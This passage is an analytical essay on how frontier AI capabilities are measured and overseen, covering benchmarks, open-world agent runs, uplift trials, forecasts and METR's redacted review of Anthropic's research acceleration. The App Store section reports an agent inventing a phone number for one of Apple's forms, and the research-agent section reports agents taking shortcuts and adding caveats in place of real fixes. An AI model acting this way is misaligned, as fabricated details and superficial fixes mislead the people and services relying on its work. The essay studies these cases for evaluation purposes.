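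Time saved on individual tasks may also have little effect on what a team or an industry produces. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, with no corresponding rise in downloads. With a 180 percent increase, each release involved more than twice as much coding activity as before.

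The results don't show that the AI-written code was bad. Someone also has to decide what to build, review the code, test it and prepare a release. Suppose coding takes up 36 percent of the time needed for a release and becomes 2.8 times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before. The formula for overall speed-up from the previous section gives

1 / (0.64 + 0.36 / 2.8) ≈ 1.3

which is the observed increase in releases. Other explanations fit the same numbers. Programmers might put more into each release, or spend the extra coding on projects that never reach users. Downloads also depend on how many people want new software, which a better programming agent does little to change.

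The contrast between growth in agent use and benchmark gains is even larger inside OpenAI. By October, the typical researcher was running agents for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays a day, 11 times as much as in May, according to Infobae. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that the best models improved by 16.4 points on OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index over the year from August 2025. Epoch AI's estimate for the period since late 2024 is 14 points a year, so the pace on OpenAI's version is only about 17 percent higher.

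Research done with agents in the autumn may not affect a released model until months later, and the two index figures cover overlapping periods, so the full effect could be larger. But an 11-fold rise in the use of agents does not mean that research has become 11 times as fast. OpenAI makes a similar point about the number of experiments per researcher, which reached a record in August while the available computing power was also growing. It expects the hardest tasks to automate to take up more of researchers' time and limit progress.

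Researchers value the agents. In a survey, the typical researcher said they would give up 30 percent of their team's computing power, or 40 percent of its staff, to keep the best coding agents for three months. Another OpenAI poll found that 27 of 28 researchers would rather have the newest internal model than a mid-career engineer with a model from 2024. The questions were hypothetical, and people are poor judges of how much time AI saves them, but such strong preferences would be surprising if the agents were of little use.

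Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds that AI is automating some parts of AI research while people remain involved, but that research as a whole hasn't become significantly faster.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes to a different conclusion about Anthropic, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Naam, METR judges that by October 2026 AI-assisted research probably accounted for most of the near-doubling in Anthropic's pace of improvement. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the increase, but their analysis does not establish how much came from AI. METR and the economists agree that Anthropic's models improved faster. Determining why would require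 an estimate of how fast the models would have improved with the same money and computing power but without AI agents.

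## What can be learned without a benchmark?

Researchers can learn about AI capabilities without building a large set of tasks. They can give an agent one long project and study what it does, pose a problem that nobody has solved, compare people who have AI help with people who don't, or ask experts for forecasts. Each method avoids some weaknesses of benchmarks, but none can cheaply produce comparable scores for every new model.

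### One long project, studied closely

An open-world evaluation gives an agent one or a few long, realistic tasks, and researchers judge the result mainly by reading the record of what it did. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) argues for this method because developers may train models on benchmark-like tasks, and because an agent may score too low for reasons unrelated to the skill being tested, such as a puzzle that a website uses to keep out bots. A person can step in to solve such puzzles in a single run, but not in hundreds. The aim is to find out what an agent can do under good conditions, before the ability becomes cheap and widespread.

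Kapoor and colleagues tested whether an agent could publish an app in Apple's App Store. They chose a simple breathing exercise app because they were more interested in whether the agent could handle certificates, a privacy policy and Apple's forms. The agent, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, built and submitted the app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. The researchers stepped in five times, four times because of Apple's rules or a software crash and once because the agent had lost track of its login details.

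The run cost about $1,000, but building the app and submitting it to Apple cost only $25. The agent spent the rest on checking whether Apple had replied. Partway through, it found a cheaper way to check, which cut the cost from $35 an hour to $3. Ten days at the original rate would have cost $8,400. The agent also invented a phone number for one of Apple's forms, and the finished app has a sound switch that does nothing. A test that recorded only Apple's approval would not have shown any of this.

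The compiler project at Anthropic was much larger. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents worked for two weeks, using just under $20,000 of computing, and wrote a 100,000-line compiler that can build the Linux kernel for three types of processor. The compiler still relies on GCC for a step in starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and the code it generates is less efficient than GCC's, even when all of GCC's optimisations are turned off.

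It is hard to say how much of this the agents could have done alone. Carlini, whose time isn't included in the $20,000, put most of his effort into tests and feedback to keep them on track. When all 16 got stuck on the same bug in the kernel, he had GCC compile most of the files so that each agent could look for faults in a different part.

Outsiders could at least inspect the code. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) summarises a review by the compiler expert Chris Lattner, who was generally impressed. Kapoor and colleagues write that other reactions were more divided because some people compared the compiler with what agents could do before, and others with what a good compiler engineer would produce. They recommend that evaluators state exactly what a success would show.

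Carlini has also given this project to earlier models. Claude Opus 4.5 was the first to write a compiler that passed large test suites, but its compiler couldn't compile any large real project, while Opus 4.6's could. Repeating an open-world task with successive models can therefore show progress, although later models may have seen the published compiler in training.

### Research questions with unpublished answers

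One way to avoid this problem is to use unpublished work. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), the study mentioned earlier, calls its method a shadow evaluation because the agent works on the same question as an unpublished paper. Each agent had $3,000 for model use over the six days, and extra money for processors. The researchers who wrote the original papers scored the results 2 and 1 out of 6.

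The agents did all the engineering without help, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing faulty servers. Their first ideas resembled the authors' own, but the agents abandoned these ideas after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers kept finding serious faults in the drafts, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of trying a new approach. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

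A score of 1 or 2 wouldn't have shown any of this. But AI as Normal Technology reports that the team spent over a hundred hours reading the logs. At $100 an hour, that time would cost more than $10,000, at least three times the cost of model use for the two agents.

Sending the papers to a conference for blind review would be cheaper for the evaluators but less reliable. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same papers, each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the ones that are accepted. If a weak paper has a 10 percent chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 such papers has an 88 percent chance of getting at least one accepted.

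### Is one attempt enough?

Whether a sample of one is enough depends on the claim. One approved app is enough to show that an agent can get an app approved, and it gives Apple reason to prepare for spam even if the next three attempts would have failed. But one success is weak evidence of how often an agent would succeed. One attempt each is also too few to rank two agents, because the same agent's results may vary more between attempts than the two agents differ.

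One failure is weaker evidence. Kirgis and colleagues ran their two main experiments with Claude Opus 4.8, then repeated one with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a different scaffold. None of the three produced an acceptable paper. An agent that could write one 60 percent of the time would still fail three times in a row in about 6 percent of cases, so the three failures alone rule out only a high success rate.

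The logs strengthen the conclusion, because many of the same faults appeared with both questions and both models. If each run had failed for a different reason, bad luck would be a better explanation. The logs also suggest that a larger budget wouldn't have made the two main runs succeed, since they left most of their money unused. But GPT-5.6 Sol spent its $3,000 in just over two days, so more money might have helped it.

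Logs require interpretation, however, and the researchers disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, had poor judgment or became stuck on an early idea. The core team also discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The team published the reviews and many of the logs so that others could check its interpretation.

Selective publication is a further problem. If 20 teams try an ambitious project and only the one that succeeds writes about it, readers learn that success is possible but may think it is typical. Teams could prevent this by announcing projects before starting them.

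### Problems that nobody has solved

An unsolved problem has no answer that could leak, unlike a problem whose answer is only unpublished. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) therefore tests models on 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied. The set is a benchmark in that its tasks and scoring rule are fixed, but it has no answer key. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, chose conjectures whose solution by a person would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

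Models must write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program check every logical step. They can prove or disprove a conjecture, so a false conjecture is still a fair task. Epoch's other set of open problems, which relies on checking programs, lacks this advantage. Epoch estimates that 10 to 40 percent of those problems have no solution of the required kind, and it removed two in July 2026 because their checkers were unreliable.

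Lean can settle whether a proof is correct, but SiliconANGLE (2026) points out that a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and decide whether the result matters. Someone also has to check that the problem is unsolved. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but it had found existing solutions in the literature.

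In the main test, five models had one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the others solved none. Astra's run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per solution. Further attempts, some with larger budgets, raised the number solved to five, at a total cost of over $220,000.

Even this small score depended on the budget. Astra's prices weren't public at the time, so Epoch calculated costs using a cheaper model's prices, and attempts could cost almost twice as much as intended. With the extra money, Astra disproved a conjecture from 1931 that Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem". The disproof cost $405, so Adamczewski and Bloom left it out of the score.

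We can learn little about the limits of Astra's ability from the 66 conjectures it didn't solve within the budget. Some may be beyond any living mathematician. In other cases, a model might find the right argument but run out of money while translating it into Lean, especially if it first has to rebuild standard results that Lean's library lacks. Nobody can measure a human baseline, because no person has solved the problems.

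Even a success is hard to interpret at first, since a famous problem may turn out to need only a small change to a known method. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) explains that Epoch relies on mathematicians' opinions to sort its other open problems by significance. Neither set tests whether a model can find problems worth solving.

Each problem may also stop being a valid test once someone publishes a solution, because later models may learn it in training. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 conjectures had been solved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs. None of the models tested by then had a published training cutoff later than June, so the full set was still valid for them.

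For later models, Epoch can drop the solved conjectures and compare scores on the rest, but this also removes every success of the earlier models. Astra's score on the remaining 51 conjectures is zero, because every conjecture it solved is among the 17. If a new model solved five of the 51, it would have done what no earlier system had, but nobody could say how many times better it was than Astra. The fairest comparison comes from testing all current models on the same problems before anyone solves them.

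The First Proof project uses problems that mathematicians have solved but not yet published. This ensures that every problem has a solution and gives some idea of its difficulty. For seven of the ten problems in the second round, at least one of four AI systems gave an answer that received a passing grade. But the answers were in ordinary mathematical prose, so 30 referees had to review 39 submissions, with two or three referees for each. Testing each new model requires more refereeing.

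### Comparing people with and without AI

An uplift trial measures how much AI helps people by comparing their work with and without it. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks from software projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent). At $150 an hour and about two hours per task, the programmers' pay came to roughly $74,000.

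The tasks were real work that the programmers had planned to do anyway. The measured times included writing instructions, waiting and correcting mistakes, which a benchmark leaves out. But this also means the result doesn't directly measure what the model can do.

METR (2026) then tried to update the result with tools from late 2025. Returning programmers from the first trial needed 18 percent less time with AI (confidence interval: 38 percent less to 9 percent more). New recruits needed 4 percent less (confidence interval: 15 percent less to 9 percent more). METR thinks AI probably sped up the work, and that the true speedup could be much larger than these estimates.

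A trial that sometimes forbids AI can underestimate how much time it saves, because programmers who rely on AI may refuse to join or may leave out the tasks on which they most want its help. Suppose a programmer has equal numbers of two kinds of tasks, each taking two hours without AI. AI cuts the first kind to 1.8 hours and the second to half an hour, saving her 42.5 percent of her time overall. If she submits only the first kind to the trial, the measured saving is 10 percent.

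Random assignment can't correct for tasks that never enter the trial. The bias also grows as AI becomes more useful, because fewer people are willing to work without it. METR is therefore changing the design and looking at other ways to measure productivity.

Trials can also test whether AI helps people do something dangerous. Models already outperformed experts on some biology benchmarks, but this didn't show that they could usefully help a beginner in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in which 153 novices attempted biological laboratory work that has both peaceful and harmful uses. In the trial, 5.2 percent of the people with AI completed the work, compared with 6.6 percent of those without it.

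These percentages correspond to 4 of 77 people and 5 of 76, a difference of one person. With so few successes, the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by more than three-quarters to AI nearly tripling it. A trial would need about 640 people, roughly four times as many, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate. The trial found no evidence that AI helped novices finish the work, but it was too small to provide strong evidence that AI didn't help.

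The trial also tested models that are now old. It took place in mid-2025, about seven months before the paper came out in February 2026. If the time horizon of the leading models doubles every 3.6 months, it grew almost fourfold between the trial and the paper, and about 22-fold between the trial and November 2026. Those horizons are for software tasks, and models' ability to help with laboratory work may have improved more slowly. But a company deciding in February whether to release a new model would have relied on a test of models several generations old.

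The delay matters much less when a trial finds a large effect. If AI had tripled the success rate in 2025, newer models would probably help at least as much, unless developers had added safeguards. A finding of little or no effect becomes outdated much sooner, because a better model might help more. This is a problem for developers who want to use trials to show that a model is safe.

### What forecasts add

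Forecasts are cheap and can cover events that no test can measure yet. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events in many fields. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. To qualify, an AI must outperform 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. If AGI does arrive by then, the median expert expects it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047.

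Such panels have tended to underestimate AI progress. In a tournament the institute began in 2022, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it in July 2025. One surprise doesn't prove that a forecaster was careless, since events with a 2.3 percent chance sometimes happen, but the institute wrote in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

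Kirgis and colleagues ran a small test of this kind by asking twelve of their collaborators for predictions before sharing any results. The collaborators judged the agents' weakness at research fairly well but underestimated their engineering. The median collaborator gave the agents' papers a 30 percent chance of at least a weak acceptance, and most correctly expected the agents to take shortcuts. But nine of the eleven who answered another question expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't fix, and the agents handled nearly all the technical obstacles.

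Moving every forecast forward to correct for past mistakes would be risky, because the next error could be in the other direction. Forecasts also depend on the tests they might replace. Experts base their views partly on benchmark scores, and many forecasting questions are about future scores because these are easy to check. An accurate forecast of scores on a flawed benchmark can still provide little information about real work. Asking a developer's staff what a model can do now relies on better information, but they have a stake in the answer.

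Forecasts are most useful for deciding what to prepare for and which expensive tests to run first. An open-world evaluation could change many minds if experts disagree widely about whether agents can do a kind of work, but the money may be better spent elsewhere if nearly all of them expect success. Their record suggests that some of the tasks they consider out of reach are also worth testing.

| Method | Cost | Delay | Repeatability | Realism |
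|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-world evaluation | About $1,000 to $20,000 of computing in the examples here, plus many hours of expert time | Days or weeks to run, longer to read the logs | Low, because conditions change and people may intervene | High for the project chosen, unknown for others |
| Unsolved problems | About $20,000 for one model on the Erdős set | Up to three days per attempt | High until someone publishes the solutions | High for solving research problems, none for choosing them |
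| Uplift trial | Tens of thousands of dollars in pay for a small software trial, probably more for a laboratory | Months | Low, as it needs new participants and people willing to work without AI | High, but measures people and AI together |
| Expert forecast | Low | Weeks | High, since panels can answer the same questions again | Indirect, because nobody observes the model at work |

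## Who can see how capable the newest models are?

The people who know most about a new model's abilities usually work for the company that made it. They can test it months before release, spend as much as they like on the tests, and watch how colleagues use it. Outsiders have to wait for the release or ask the company for early access.

By then the developer may have a better model. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR staff who examined Anthropic's research in autumn 2026 learned of three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which Anthropic had finished training between July and October. According to the newsletter thezvi, an earlier estimate put Anthropic's progress at about 1.7 times its former pace, and including the recent internal models raised the estimate to about 1.9. Someone who had data only on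 released models would have seen less of the acceleration.

| Observer | What it can usually see | Who pays | Main conflict or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Unreleased models, private tests, internal usage | The developer | It judges its own product |
| Contracted evaluator | Whatever the developer provides | The developer | It may want another contract |
| Nonprofit evaluator such as METR | Released models, and internal ones by agreement | Donors, with free access and tokens from developers | It needs developers to keep granting access |
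| Academics | Released models and published scores | Universities and grants | Small budgets and late access |
| Government institute | Released models, and some others by agreement | Taxpayers | It depends on cooperation and political support |
| Public | Published scores and its own experience | Users | It can't check most claims |

A developer can have reasons both to overstate and to understate its models' capabilities. High capability attracts customers and investors, but it can also trigger costly requirements under the company's own safety policy. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR's findings came out in November, so it had reasons both to welcome evidence of fast progress and to play it down.

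Nonprofit evaluators avoid some of this. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that donations fund METR. METR's *Featured Research* says it accepts no payment for risk assessments, though companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens. Free tokens are valuable when testing one model can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Access to unreleased models is even more valuable because donors can't buy it. An evaluator might therefore soften its criticism to keep its access, although METR has publicly criticised Anthropic.

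### When the tests no longer rule anything out

A developer that wants to release a model without extra safeguards needs an upper bound on what the model can do, and a saturated test can't supply one. In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Opus 4.6 did so well on the automated tests that they could no longer rule this out. Anthropic relied instead on a survey of 16 of its own researchers, who said the model couldn't do it.

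If the 16 had been a random sample, as many as 17 percent of Anthropic's researchers could have disagreed with them, at the 95 percent confidence level. The main weakness is that colleagues who use a model in similar ways can all miss the same ability, and a larger survey wouldn't fix that. They also work for the company that wants to release the model.

METR (2026) found similar faults in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, in which Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR thought the report's survey of how staff used the model provided little evidence, because it had too few participants and its questions were too coarse. Earlier METR research had also shown that people answer such questions inaccurately. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR added that AI could speed up research dangerously before automating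 all of it, a possibility Anthropic's argument did not cover.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence that appeared after the release. Its own tests suggested that the model couldn't do research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any of them. Such evidence is useful, but it comes too late to inform the decision to release a model. Outsiders also couldn't check much of the original case. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that it relied substantially on non-public evidence, including Anthropic's internal research tests and its monitoring for signs of acceleration.

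OpenAI handled uncertainty about hacking differently. When it released GPT-5.3-Codex, also in February 2026, it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the "High" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. It treated the model as High anyway, because it couldn't rule that level out.

When tests can neither establish a danger nor exclude it, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. If safeguards are only for models that someone has shown to be dangerous, a model in this position goes without them. If they are for every model that nobody has shown to be safe, it gets them. A simple way to choose is to add safeguards when

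*p* × *L* > *S*

where *p* is the chance that the model has the dangerous ability, *L* is the damage the safeguards would prevent if it does, and *S* is what they cost. If *L* is $1 billion and *S* is $10 million, the safeguards are worthwhile whenever *p* is above 1 percent. A developer who wants to leave them out has to show that *p* is lower than that, which 16 opinions can't do.

The same calculation may explain why companies take some precautions more readily than others. A filter that blocks hacking requests costs much less than halting a training programme, so a company can more easily accept it without proof of danger. The company pays for the precaution, but other people would suffer most of the damage, so a company that counts only its own losses will demand too much evidence before acting.

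### Will today's benchmarks still rule out danger in mid-2027?

Some in the field predict that by mid-2027 no benchmark from 2026 or earlier will be able to rule out dangerous capabilities in the leading models. This may be too pessimistic, since models still fail most of the Erdős conjectures and the largest programs in MirrorCode. If GPT-6 Astra had a time horizon of 40 hours in September 2026 and horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the best models will reach about 270 hours, or roughly seven weeks of work, by July 2027. Some of these conjectures and programs may well still be too hard for them.

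But failing a test rules out a danger only if a dangerous model would have passed it. A model could be unable to prove any of Erdős's conjectures and still be a very dangerous hacker. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a model can carry out a serious cyberattack, and that only models with this ability can pass a certain test. If 95 percent of such models pass, a failure lowers the chance to about 1 percent. If the test is so hard that only 10 percent of them pass, a failure lowers it to just 18 percent.

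A useful test must therefore be too hard for the current model but no harder than the dangerous activity. As models approach the dangerous level, fewer tests meet both conditions. Once a model reaches that level, no accurate test can be reassuring, however much the test's builders spend.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's decisions suggest that, for AI research and hacking, their own tests were already close to this point in early 2026. The prediction will probably hold for those two dangers unless progress slows. It is less certain to hold for every danger, because it would be refuted by a single narrow test that any dangerous model would pass and the leading models still fail. The prediction also covers only benchmarks, not other evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive access to Anthropic's internal data, agrees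 with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models as of mid-July were low.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR gained that access through an investigation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the investigation lasted from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. That is roughly 1,100 hours of work.

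According to thezvi, the investigators saw test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and headcount, staff surveys, and spending on AI agents. They also interviewed about 15 key employees. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld data it considered too sensitive.

The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast Anthropic's models gained points on it before and after October 2025, and found that the later pace was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

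Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio was 1.4. One possible reason for the difference is that the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress. Suppose the company now gains 14 points a year and used to gain 10, but the index recorded only 7.4 of those 10. The true ratio would be 1.4, but the measured ratio would be 1.9. Another possible reason is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

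The index is also biased towards easily checked tasks, as mentioned earlier, so METR's overall judgment is less precise than its measurement. Its estimate of about 2 applies only to well-specified tasks, and even for those METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

METR is confident that training compute did not grow faster than before. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but calls this judgment substantially uncertain. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and without AI the pace would have been about 1.2.

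Anthropic's staff believe the effect on their own work is much larger. In informal polls and interviews, users of the best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Such self-reports may be unreliable. In a separate survey on AI use, METR (2026) found that respondents thought AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew how badly people had judged their AI speed-ups in the past. A preliminary look at respondents' publications also suggested that the highest estimates were exaggerated.

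### Working backwards from one number

Outsiders can try to infer some of what they aren't allowed to see. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more work Anthropic's researchers must be getting done if AI has doubled the pace of progress. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation and did not see the unredacted report.

Models improve partly because developers use more training compute and partly because they find better methods. If each used to contribute half of the progress and only methods are now improving faster, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, since 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2. If methods used to contribute two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, partly because AI may not have caused all of the speed-up.

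Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a standard economic model,

speed of finding methods = labour*ᵃ* × compute¹⁻*ᵃ*

where *a* expresses how much labour matters. Cotra assumes that *a* is one-half. With the same amount of compute, finding methods two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much labour. She raises this to about ten because researchers find the easiest improvements first, so each further one takes more work.

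Cotra points out that 10 is surprisingly close to the 12 that staff reported, but the agreement is weak evidence because the result depends heavily on *a*. For methods to improve three times as fast, labour has to rise about fivefold if *a* is 0.7 and 39-fold if *a* is 0.3. METR saw internal data on how Anthropic's methods were improving that might narrow this range, but readers can't use it.

### What the redactions hide

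METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the key evidence. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

Readers can therefore examine the 1.9 estimate and argue about the choices behind it. They can't check why METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI, because Anthropic redacted the reasons, as Cotra notes. Anthropic also redacted METR's analysis of what might slow progress. These redacted parts matter most for judging whether the acceleration will continue. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but changed its mind several times as it received more detailed information.

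METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR's team disagreed about some of the conclusions. Even a reader who fully trusts METR's honesty might weigh the evidence differently.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a reply included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He acknowledged that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. This is a good reason not to publish the details, but a weaker reason to withhold them from a second evaluator or a regulator who agrees to confidentiality. If another team read the same 100 pages and reached the same conclusions, the public would have more reason to trust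 those conclusions without learning any of Anthropic's methods.

### A threshold at two

The difference between 1.9 and 2 matters mainly because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at 2. According to Cotra, Anthropic crosses it when its models improve at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI automation is a plausible cause of the speedup.

In August, Anthropic's public risk report stated that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration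 of 1.97. The public statement may have been accurate, but it hid how close to two Anthropic thought the figure was.

METR concluded that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the threshold. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met it.

The published evidence isn't enough to determine whether the pace of progress has doubled. The confidence interval for the speedup is 1.5 to 2.8 times, with two well within that range, and METR's comparison period, March 2024 to October 2025, may not include the fastest earlier pace. The answer also depends on whether all of the acceleration counts or only the part caused by AI. METR guesses that AI caused 80 percent of it, which would mean AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level. A company that interprets its own threshold can choose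 among these readings, and outsiders who have seen only the public report can't tell whether it chose well.

### What regulators can demand

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents and, if those are insufficient or it suspects a serious risk, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model through its programming interface or to the source code, and it can fine developers who refuse.

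The Commission still has to know what to ask for. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them and report serious incidents, so much of its information comes from the companies it regulates. The Act's duties also centre on models that developers place on the market. One of its explanatory recitals says that, under certain conditions, these duties shouldn't apply to a model used purely for internal processes. So it is unclear how much the Commission could learn about a model like the ones METR saw, which sped up research before any customer could use them.

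Government institutes have more technical experience but often less legal power. The UK's AI Security Institute tests some models before release, but developers provide them voluntarily. A developer that dislikes the results could offer less access next time. In the United States, the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves.

Illinois has taken another approach with a law on audits. An auditor can check whether a developer ran the tests it promised, counted the answers correctly and followed its own policy. An audit might have caught the missing survey answer that Anthropic counted as a no. But it can't make a saturated test informative. A developer whose policy allows it to rely on 16 opinions can comply fully and still know little about what the model can do.

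Regulators also need people who can tell a weak evaluation from a strong one, and few people can. METR provides technical assistance to the European AI Office and works with the UK institute, so several governments draw on some of the same expertise and may miss the same problems METR misses.

### What each remedy would make visible

Public funding would mainly improve what outsiders know about released models. It could pay for human baselines, repeated runs and large token budgets, and evaluators would no longer have to rely on gifts from developers. But a grant can't buy access to a model that its developer won't share. Governments also have their own interests, especially if they want domestic companies to beat foreign competitors.

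Sharing the logs of test runs costs much less than repeating the runs. Anyone with HAL's logs, for example, could look for cheating, broken tasks or poor scaffolds without paying to run the tests again. A second team could also check the first team's interpretation, which matters most for open-world evaluations. But public logs reveal tasks and solutions, which may end up in later models' training data. Evaluators can delay publication until they retire a task, or give approved researchers access earlier. Outside evaluators can share logs from unreleased models only if developers allow the runs and agree to release the logs.

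Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company for long periods, could see its newest models. Anthropic has committed to having them, and McCandlish describes METR's investigation as a separate project that illustrates their value. A permanent team could follow new models as they appear. During METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic, a time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would have grown by about 60 percent, so a report on the models available at the start would have been out of date by the end.

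How much the public learns from embedded evaluators depends on the terms of their appointment. If a company chooses the evaluators, can end their access and can redact their reasons, readers mostly have to take their conclusions on trust. Fixed appointments would make it harder for the company to punish criticism. Evaluators could also have the right to show a regulator their full findings, even when they can't publish them. thezvi goes further and wants the US Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the unredacted report, which would give legislators the evidence without the company's consent.
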